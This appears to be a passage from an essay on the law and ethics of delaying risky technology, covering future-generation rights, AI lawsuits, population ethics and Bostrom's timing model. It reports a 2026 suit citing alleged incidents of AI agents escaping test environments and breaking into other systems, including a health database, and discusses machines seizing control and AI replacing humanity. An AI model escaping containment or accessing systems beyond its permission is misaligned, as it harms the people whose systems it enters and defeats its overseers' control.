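Some human rights experts think the law should go further. Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023), in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, hold that people not yet born are legally entitled to human rights. They argue mainly that human rights law protects all members of the human family and contains no time limit. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* contrasts this with recent UN documents that refer only to future generations' "interests". The difference matters in practice because Liebenberg and colleagues think rights-holders need a remedy. Under Principle 30, states must ensure that representatives of future generations can bring cases to court.

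Under Principle 29, future people count as victims if they face a substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk of a violation, so their representatives would not have to wait for the injury to happen. This would remove much of the difficulty that the woman in the year 4000 faces under the American test.

Under Principle 9, on precaution, states must take all reasonable steps to prevent or minimise harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern that someone's conduct may violate future people's rights. They must take an especially strong approach when the conduct threatens irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life. The burden of proof always falls on whoever wants to start or continue the conduct, and it becomes heavier as the threat becomes larger, wider or harder to repair.

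The last part improves on a simple demand for proof of safety. A developer testing a new crop in a greenhouse would have to prove much less than one releasing an organism that could never be recalled. But Sunstein's objection to strong precaution still applies when no option can meet the burden of proof, and Principle 9 does not specify what a government should do then.

Several other principles concern technology directly. Liebenberg and colleagues count each of the following as a violation by a state:

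- developing or using AI systems that threaten future generations' full enjoyment of their human rights
- developing or using weapons of mass destruction
- producing hazardous waste that the generation producing it cannot safely dispose of
- failing to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to future people's rights, including genetic engineering and geoengineering

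The item on waste would condemn many nuclear programmes if their waste has no safe permanent store. Private companies must also look for threats that their products pose to future people's rights, disclose them and prevent the harm. Restrictions that states impose for the sake of future generations must not nullify the human rights of people alive now.

The definition of future generations covers generations that do not yet exist "but will exist", which creates a difficulty for the largest risks. If a technology killed everyone, no later generations would exist, so under this definition there would be no later victims. Feinberg's theory of rights had the same odd result. Principle 9's concern for the Earth's ability to sustain human life suggests that the drafters would not welcome this result, and the rights of people alive at the time would still count.

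The Principles were drafted by experts and are not a treaty, so they do not themselves bind any state. The 58 people who endorsed them, many of them current or former UN human rights officials, did so in a personal capacity. The drafters describe the text partly as a statement of existing law and partly as a "progressive interpretation and development" of it, which makes it hard to tell how much is already binding. Courts need not agree with the Principles. The German court, for example, took the view that unborn people hold no fundamental rights under the German constitution.

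*Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) followed with a longer defence, about 250 pages in Human Rights Quarterly. The drafters had promised it as a full explanation of each principle and the sources that support it. Because all seven members of the drafting group are among its authors, it is a useful guide to what they meant but not independent evidence that courts accept the principles.

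### Suing over a harm that has not happened

Climate plaintiffs could point to floods, smoke and heat they had already experienced, and to decades of measurements and a broad scientific consensus about the cause. A person who fears that a new technology will cause a catastrophe may have no past harm or comparable evidence to cite. In the German case, the judges could compare planned emissions with an estimate of how much Germany could still emit, but no similar budget exists for the risk of human extinction.

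Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in 2025. He wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, that he wanted to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it demonstrated the kind of safety measures it had itself called for. The court dismissed the suit in September 2025. It found the harms he described, such as lost jobs and damage to Hawaiian culture, too speculative, and emphasised this by italicising words such as "could", "may" and "potential" in his complaint. It also found that he had not shown the harms would affect him differently from other residents, and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.

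Hunt also had not shown that the order he wanted would help, since other companies could still offer similar systems in Hawaii. He cited a 2007 decision that let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though regulation by one country would not stop global warming. The District Court for the District of Hawaii replied that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge and Hunt had no comparable right under any statute. Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to conserve natural resources, did not help him either, because it binds the government and not private companies.

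The court allowed Hunt to try again on his other claims. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that by October he had filed an amended complaint and a new request to stop the use of AI in the state, and that the judge ordered OpenAI to respond to the request. Federal judges elsewhere have been similarly strict. In 2024 a California judge dismissed a suit about AI's risks to humanity and told the plaintiffs that they were not at a town hall meeting. Inside Class Actions describes a July 2026 ruling that users of Google's Gemini lacked standing because they complained about what it could do with their data and did not identify anything it had done.

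When courts require a personal injury, a neighbour threatened by a factory can sue, but nobody seems to have a special reason to complain about a technology that threatens everybody equally. The Montana court's approach seems better, because an injury to one person is no less serious when others suffer it too.

The requirement that harm be imminent is harder to satisfy. In the invented case, launching now has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, which is a terrible risk, but nobody would call the deaths "certainly impending". Federal courts have sometimes accepted a smaller chance of harm. In 2006 an appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing skin cancer, but the group had nearly half a million members, so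 a few of them would probably develop it.

A 2 percent chance is 4,000 times as large, but the same argument does not work for the launch. The members' risks of skin cancer were largely independent, whereas everyone shares the risk from the launch, so there is a 98 percent chance that it will kill no member of any group. If judges adopted this distinction, which Curran also draws, as a rule of standing, they could hear a case about a handful of cancers but not one about the end of humanity. That seems a good reason to judge a feared injury by its size as well as its probability.

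Nuisance law already does something like this. In Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, an Illinois village sued the company that ran a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine, fearing that the ground would sink and release the chemicals. No harm had happened yet, and the company had government permits, but in 1981 the state supreme court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste. The majority thought a serious injury was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but argued that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is very severe. His approach has the same structure as the sliding burden of proof in Principle 9.

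Even under Ryan's approach, a court needs evidence of how the harm would happen. The judges in Illinois heard experts explain how a mine collapses. AI experts disagree much more about how a catastrophe would happen and how likely it is.

### The suits of 2026

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names them as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. According to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, the groups want a judge to stop the companies from building or deploying any system more capable than their best existing ones. They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

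They cite a series of incidents in which AI agents allegedly escaped from test environments and entered other people's computer systems, including a government health database. They also cite the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent. Such statements make it difficult for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But they do not prove that the danger is imminent, and a company could point out that Amodei's estimate also implies a 75 percent chance of things going well.

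The groups make a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge a business practice because it violates another law. They argue that the practice here is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reports the groups' view that California law allows a freeze now, before any mass-casualty event.

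The groups sued in state court, so they do not have to pass the federal standing test, but the Unfair Competition Law has its own standing rule. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. Voters then changed the rule after complaints about lawyers who brought cases without an injured client. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the challenged practice.

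The groups answer that they had to move resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy that it considered illegal. The California Supreme Court held that such spending can count as a loss of money or property if the practice threatens the organisation's mission and the organisation did not spend the resources merely to prepare a lawsuit. Federal law is stricter, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes.

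The groups therefore have a reasonable chance of meeting California's rule, though each needs evidence of what it spent and why. This may be easier for the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that can say it had to move staff from other work to deal with chatbots, than for the Alliance for Secure AI, whose ordinary work is about AI. The companies could argue that money spent on the harms of existing chatbots does not give anyone standing to stop models that don't exist yet. The groups would probably reply that the unlawful practice is building systems that the companies cannot control, which has already cost the groups money.

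Standing would only get the groups a hearing. OpenAI argued against Hunt that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from using a lawful product (MLex, 2025), and it could make the same argument here. California courts have accepted nuisance claims about products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. But in that case, lead had already poisoned children. The hacking incidents are actual harms too, though a judge might think they justify stricter security rather than a freeze on all more capable models.

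The order would also be hard to administer. A judge would have to decide what makes one model more capable than another and when the freeze could end. California courts can decline to make orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would involve them in complex economic policy, so a court could raise an objection similar to the one that defeated Juliana. Suing five companies together partly answers the objection in the Hawaii case that rivals would carry on, but it does not reach developers in other countries.

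In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks from users, including children. A state statute lets him sue over unfair trade practices in the public interest, so his office doesn't need to find an injured client or show that the office itself lost money.

On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked the court for a temporary order. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The condition on development is milder than the freeze that the Californian groups want. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry. In *Florida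 attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, Tom's Hardware doubts that the order could control what OpenAI does outside Florida, because the statute provides for statewide injunctions.

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight other states had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. As of early December, no ruling had been reported on Florida's motion or on the freeze that the non-profit groups requested.

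The non-profit groups warn of human extinction, and the Heat Initiative's chief executive said they were protecting children's "entire future", but she meant children who are already alive. Unborn people are not plaintiffs in the California or Florida case, but they could benefit if either court orders restraint, and the court would not have to decide whether they have rights. A lawsuit over a danger that will begin only after everyone now living has died would still need another basis. A legislature could provide one by giving an official the power to sue for future generations, much as Florida's attorney general can sue for the public.

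## How much should the whole future count? 1984 to today

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

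With today's population of about 8 billion, the larger war would kill only 80 million more people than the smaller one. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of the smaller war recover, nearly all of civilised history is still to come. Parfit thought people who want the greatest sum of happiness could agree with him, and so could people who care more about science, art and justice, because the greatest achievements in those areas probably lie in the future.

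Arguments about nuclear weapons had often left out the effects on future generations. McMahan (1986) thought this was perhaps the most important fault in asking whether it is better to be "red or dead", because the question leaves out what a nuclear war would do to the generations that follow.

### Bostrom on delay and risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives the future could contain if humanity one day settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to have about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run simulated human minds, and those lives counted too, the loss would be about 10²⁹ (1 followed by 29 zeros) lives a second.

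Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the greatest expected sum of well-being should aim to minimise existential risk, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a minute fraction of the possible lives, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of them. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

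Suppose that in the invented case, a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a hundred years, if the launch does not kill everyone. That makes 10¹⁶ possible future people. Waiting ten years cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, which gains 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives in expectation. Waiting also prevents 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, but this hardly affects the total.

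Even if the delay shortened this future by ten years, it would lose only 100 million possible lives, a millionth of what it gains. On these numbers, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in 100 million.

However, the argument does not support every form of restraint. Losing most of humanity's potential also counts as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent ban on a technology our descendants needed could be one. The argument also does not support a pause that leaves the risk as high as before.

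### Whether possible lives count

The 100 trillion lives are a reason to wait only if it is better for happy people to exist than not. The total view implies that it is, but it also leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

This conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid. Parfit imagined a world, A, where everyone has an excellent life. He then added a second group of the same size, out of contact with the first, whose lives are less good but well worth living. This larger world, A+, does not seem worse than A, because the extra people harm nobody. In the next step, the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses, until everyone is equally well off. This world, B, seems better than A+. It follows that B is not worse than A, even though everyone in B is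 worse off than anyone in A and B's only advantage is that it has more people. If adding the extra people made the world better, as the total view implies, then B is better than A, and repeating the steps eventually leads to the repugnant conclusion.

The alternatives also have problems. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that the average view can rank adding a few people with miserable lives above adding many people whose lives are good but below average, because the larger group may lower the average more. "Critical-level" views count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds a fixed threshold above zero. They can also rank adding miserable people above adding a larger number whose lives are worth living but fall below the threshold. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several conditions that each look compelling. Greaves concludes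 that choosing a view seems to mean choosing which intuition one minds giving up least.

Many people deny that we have any moral reason to create happy people. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On a narrow person-affecting view, only the prospects of people now alive count, not the 100 trillion possible lives.

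Bostrom thought that people who hold a person-affecting view should still care about extinction, since it would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from everyone alive. He considered this a disaster roughly as large as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important without outweighing everything else. But if new technology might give living people vastly longer and better lives, they also have a strong reason to want it before they die. Someone with this view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom examined this tradeoff again in a 2026 paper.

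Another common view is that there is an asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines it as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but need not create good ones. This fits what most people think about having children, which is that a couple should not conceive a child who will live in constant agony but do nothing wrong by declining to have a happy one.

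If happy lives count for nothing, as the asymmetry holds, it seems better that nobody should live after us, because any long future will contain some miserable lives. One way to avoid this disturbing conclusion is Mogensen's suggestion that happy lives can justify creating people without requiring us to create them. On this view, humanity may continue but has no duty to do so for the sake of future happy people.

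| View | What it implies for waiting ten years in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Total | Waiting gains 100 trillion lives in expectation |
| Critical-level | Waiting gains a great deal if most future lives would be above the threshold, but a longer future is worse if most would be below it |
| Average | Waiting is better if later people would live better than people have so far, but their number matters much less |
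| Narrow person-affecting | Greater safety for the living competes with the harm the delay does to those who need the technology |
| Asymmetry | Possible happy lives give no duty to wait, but possible misery is a reason to hold back a technology that might cause it |

The case for waiting is therefore overwhelming on only some of these views. On the others, it depends largely on how waiting would affect people alive today, or on how good the future is likely to be.

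### Discounting the future

One could accept that future lives matter and still give them less weight the later they come. With a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, one death now counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now (1.01^500 ≈ 145).

In the invented case, if 10 million people are born each year for a billion years, this discounting would make them count for only as much as about 1 billion lives today. In expectation, waiting would then add future lives equivalent to about 10 million today, fewer than the 80 million deaths it would prevent among people now alive.

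Parfit thought pure time preference, which means caring less about harms just because they happen later, was indefensible. Nobody proposes that we care less about the victims of our actions by some percentage for each yard between us and them, and he saw no better reason to do so for each year. He argued that people confuse time itself with other things that often go along with it.

Economic growth can be a reason to discount the money we might save for later generations. If they are richer than we are, an extra dollar will do them less good. But this argument doesn't apply to deaths, since a death is no less bad when the victim is rich. It also fails if later generations turn out to be poorer.

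Uncertainty is another reason given for counting future deaths less. Doctors may cure cancer before a waste store leaks in 400 years, in which case the leak would kill fewer people. That makes the deaths less likely, but no less important if they happen. Uncertainty also doesn't grow by a steady percentage each year, and some events become more likely over longer periods, as with a container that will probably last the century but may be almost certain to fail eventually.

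Parfit found the argument from investment the hardest to assess. Suppose a policy will cause a child to be born with a deformity in twenty years, and we plan to pay compensation. If investments do well, we may need to set aside only a tenth of the sum today. This makes compensation cheaper, but the deformity matters just as much. If nobody will pay, perhaps because no one can tell which deformities the policy caused, the saving is irrelevant.

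One practical worry about never discounting is that a small benefit lasting a million years could justify almost any sacrifice now. Parfit answered that we may instead hold that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. This seems better than discounting, under which we should also prevent a small disaster soon rather than a huge one later, even if preventing either required the same sacrifice. The limit on sacrifice has less force when we would be causing the harm. Parfit thought a government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead.

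### Whether there will be a long future

Uncertainty about survival is a legitimate reason to expect less from the future, and the philosopher David Thorstad uses it to object to arguments like Bostrom's. People who want to make existential risk a priority often say that the risk is very high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that a high risk can make preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because if we survive one danger, another will probably kill us soon.

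In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, three centuries 0.51, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so the future has an expected value of only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the expected value is nearly a thousand centuries. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk adds no more than the value of a single century.

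Even if each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth only half of the present century. The reduction is worth much more if lasting safety comes soon. If the risk stays at 20 percent for two centuries and then drops permanently to 0.1 percent, the same reduction is worth about 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the reduction is worth less than half a century, because we will probably never reach safety.

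Thorstad compares two patients who face a 20 percent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the days she has.

Thorstad doubts that humanity will become much safer. Some people hope that it will become wiser, but he finds little detail about how that would reduce the risk enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, since they have more to lose and get less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the greatest risks seem to come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

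The main reply is that extinction risk need not be constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes dangers that persist, such as asteroids, from dangers that arise during a transition. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but if we survive its arrival, we may not face that risk again. Such AI might also be impossible. On this view, there may be a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. With a 5 percent chance of the billion-year future, waiting in the invented case would still gain an expected 5 trillion lives.

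Thorstad thinks this is far too generous. Without specific evidence, he would give less than one chance in a million to the hypothesis that a risk which has recently risen, and is still rising, will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there forever. At one in a million, the chance of lasting safety means that waiting gains an expected 100 million future lives, about as many as the deaths it is expected to prevent among people alive today.

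Future generations still matter a lot in Thorstad's model. If 10 billion people live in each century, 40 billion live over four centuries, and waiting gains about 400 million of those lives in expectation. This is five times the expected deaths among the living, but far less than 100 trillion. His objection therefore weakens the case for waiting less than it weakens the claim that the far future outweighs everything else.

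The possibility of lasting safety can also be a reason against waiting. If the risk of human extinction is 20 percent a century, it is about 2 percent every ten years. If the new technology would end that danger, waiting ten years would avoid one percentage point of risk from the launch but add about two from other causes. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI might bring such safety, but anyone who uses the total view to defend restraint needs to answer it.

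### Cluelessness and tiny probabilities

It is often hard to know whether an act will help or harm the distant future. In a 2000 essay, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Hitler. Almost anything we do may have such unforeseeable effects, because it changes who is born.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that completely unforeseeable effects need not trouble us, because they are as likely to be good as bad, so we can treat them as cancelling out. She thought the problem was serious when we have particular reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Pausing a technology often raises this problem. A pause may give engineers time to make the technology safe, or it may let a more careless country take the lead, and we have no reason to assume that these effects cancel out.

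We may even be unsure whether humanity's survival is good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that in his last years Parfit said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Others point to the huge numbers of animals that humans torment, or fear that we will treat conscious machines as mere tools. Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we may be largely or completely ignorant about whether the long-term future is good overall. Kruus finds that, under a strong form of this ignorance, some global health charities do more good for the money than work to reduce existential risk.

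This kind of doubt weakens Bostrom's argument considerably, but it does not make a dangerous launch acceptable. We know that killing 8 billion people would be terrible for them. Extinction would also end any chance to learn more about what makes a future good and to change course.

Another objection concerns very small probabilities. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a future with 10¹⁶ people. It saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so on the total view it is better than saving 9,000 people for certain. Most people find this hard to believe, and philosophers often call such conclusions fanatical.

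We could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but it is hard to say where to set it. *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* considers ignoring any risk of destroying the world that is below one in 10 billion, because such a risk amounts to less than one expected death among people now alive. If we also count future lives, the threshold has to be far lower, and the original problem returns.

A 1 or 2 percent chance of extinction is not tiny in this sense, since we take precautions against much smaller risks to a single airliner. But Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to the method even at 1 percent. They argue that the probabilities in these AI calculations are personal judgements, often collected from experts, rather than observed frequencies. They also argue that multiplying them by a nearly infinite future lets an advocate dismiss any present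 harm. Human rights violations, they add, could also lead to disaster by weakening democracies until they can no longer cooperate against serious threats. It would be a mistake to ignore such dangers because they are harder to model.

Their criticism applies most clearly to the strongest form of longtermism, and has less force against someone who merely includes future people among those a launch could affect. Curran's contractualist objection is different because it would remain even if the probabilities were exact.

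### Reasons for survival that do not add up lives

Some philosophers think human extinction would be a special loss for reasons other than the number of people who would have lived. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks you would still be horrified, and that much of what you do would come to seem pointless. For example, a scientist might see little reason to begin work on a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop.

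Scheffler also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, to check that the horror doesn't come only from the violent deaths of people we love. Nobody dies early, but he expects many people would still lose interest in their work, their traditions and even some of their pleasures. He concludes that we depend on the existence of later people, whom we will never meet, much more than we usually notice.

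This gives people now alive a reason to want humanity to survive, whether or not it is better for more happy people to exist. But the reason may not extend very far into the future. A researcher who needs someone to use her results doesn't obviously need humanity to last a billion years. It also seems to explain why we care about later people better than it explains what we owe them, since the reason would be much weaker for a generation that cared only about itself.

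Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) gives a reason to preserve humanity that depends less on our projects. Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that the right response to some valuable things is to preserve them rather than produce as many of them as possible. Someone who values a species of whale has reason to save it from extinction, but need not think that ten times as many whales would be ten times as good. Similarly, we could have a strong reason to keep humanity going without any duty to fill the galaxy with people.

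Frick's view supports caution about anything that might end humanity, but gives no reason to rush a technology out so that more people can live. It is harder to say how much weight this reason for caution should have against the claims of patients who will die during a delay. We can't multiply a 1 percent risk by the value of humanity, because the view doesn't assign that value a number.

### How people judge extinction

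Parfit's guess about most people was right, at least in a few countries. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two judged extinction to be "uniquely bad".

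The study randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated this with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
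| Catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues think that people given the plain version focused on the victims and overlooked the long term. The results fit this explanation fairly well, although the difference between the infertility and plain versions was not statistically significant among Americans. But people given the reminder were also told which consideration to think about, so their answers do not prove that they would have reached the same view by reflecting on their own. The last version described a future without war, crime or sadness, and many people may doubt that survival would bring one.

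Among 28 people who worked on or supported reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version. The public and the people most concerned with these risks therefore seem to see the stakes quite differently from the start.

Newer surveys show that the public does take extinction seriously. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. But they said the chance would have to be 30 and 40 percent, respectively, for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. Americans ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

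A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change how Americans ranked these priorities. But a duty to protect future generations was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction is bad. People can apparently accept this duty without thinking it outweighs everything else.

### Whether AI systems could be our posterity

Bostrom's 2003 estimate included simulated minds, and he defined existential risk in terms of intelligent life originating on Earth, not only human beings. This raises the question of whether humanity would need to survive if conscious AI systems with good lives replaced it. Some people in the AI industry think it would not. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Rich Sutton, a leading AI researcher, saying that human extinction would be acceptable if humans were really holding the universe back, a position the essay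 calls successionism.

The essay argues that the total view leads in the same direction because it gives humans no special weight. If machines could be much happier than we are while using fewer resources, maximizing total well-being might leave little room for us. The essay cites "Sharing the World with Digital Minds," by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which describes a compromise that would give such minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest.

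AI Frontiers treats people with utilitarian views at AI companies as an "insider threat". That goes well beyond its evidence, since it says that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and 5 percent because AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, but even a small group could matter if its members decide what a company builds.

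Whether machines could be our posterity depends on why we want posterity. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds that began as scans of human brains and still think much as we do. Many people would not consider this extinction in the usual sense. If we want to preserve humanity as something valuable, as Frick does, our descendants need to resemble us at least somewhat. If we care mainly about the values that will govern the future, our descendants could be very different from us, provided people had good reason to accept each change along the way. A machine that seized control would not meet this condition, even if it went on to live well.

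Scheffler's reasons could support either answer. An AI system might finish a scientist's work on cancer, though without humans there would be no patients to cure. It could preserve a language or a religion, but many believers would not think a machine was continuing their tradition.

None of these answers would entitle a developer to replace living people with machines. Even if we owe something to posterity, and machines can be part of it, living people still have a claim not to be killed. Feinberg thought voluntary extinction would violate no one's rights, but no one has asked the 8 billion people alive today for their consent.

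On the total view, even a successionist has reason to wait. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can be conscious, or whether their lives would be good. If they cannot be conscious, replacing humanity with them would leave a universe with no well-being. Spending ten years trying to find out would take up about one part in 100 million of a future that could last a billion years.

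## What restraint costs people alive now, 2016 to 2026

Many people alive now would die during a ten-year delay, even though ten years is a tiny part of a billion-year future. About 170,000 people die every day. If a technology could have saved them, anyone who delayed it needs to explain why their deaths were worth accepting.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes humanity safer. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is about AI that far exceeds human abilities, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by counting only people who already exist. Some critics compare building such AI to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill him. If the operation succeeds, he will have many more years in better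 health.

### Launching now or never

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and that the only alternative is never to launch. Launching then raises life expectancy if

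(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk up to about 97 percent.

No known treatment could do anything like this. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that Bostrom gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years on a podcast in November 2026 and called it perhaps a conservative lower bound. It adds that he has offered no clinical evidence. But the argument doesn't depend on such long lives. If a successful launch gave people just 20 extra years, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

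However, many people who want restraint still want the technology once it is safer, so a choice between now and never does not describe most real proposals well.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds safety research to the model. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion, but each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Roughly speaking, another year is worthwhile if it makes the launch safer by more than it adds to a person's chance of dying first. The best waiting time is

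*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
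|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting gains very little while people die.

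The best launch date in the model can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that date comes after 9.4 years, when launching still has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

The model's estimate of the harm from a short delay is also too high. At a death rate of 2.5 percent, 200 million people would die in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. With realistic death rates, many of the waits in the table would be longer.

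Other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. In the same example of a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a pure time preference of 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Adding this kind of caution, at a level Bostrom takes from health research, raises the wait to about 8.4 years.

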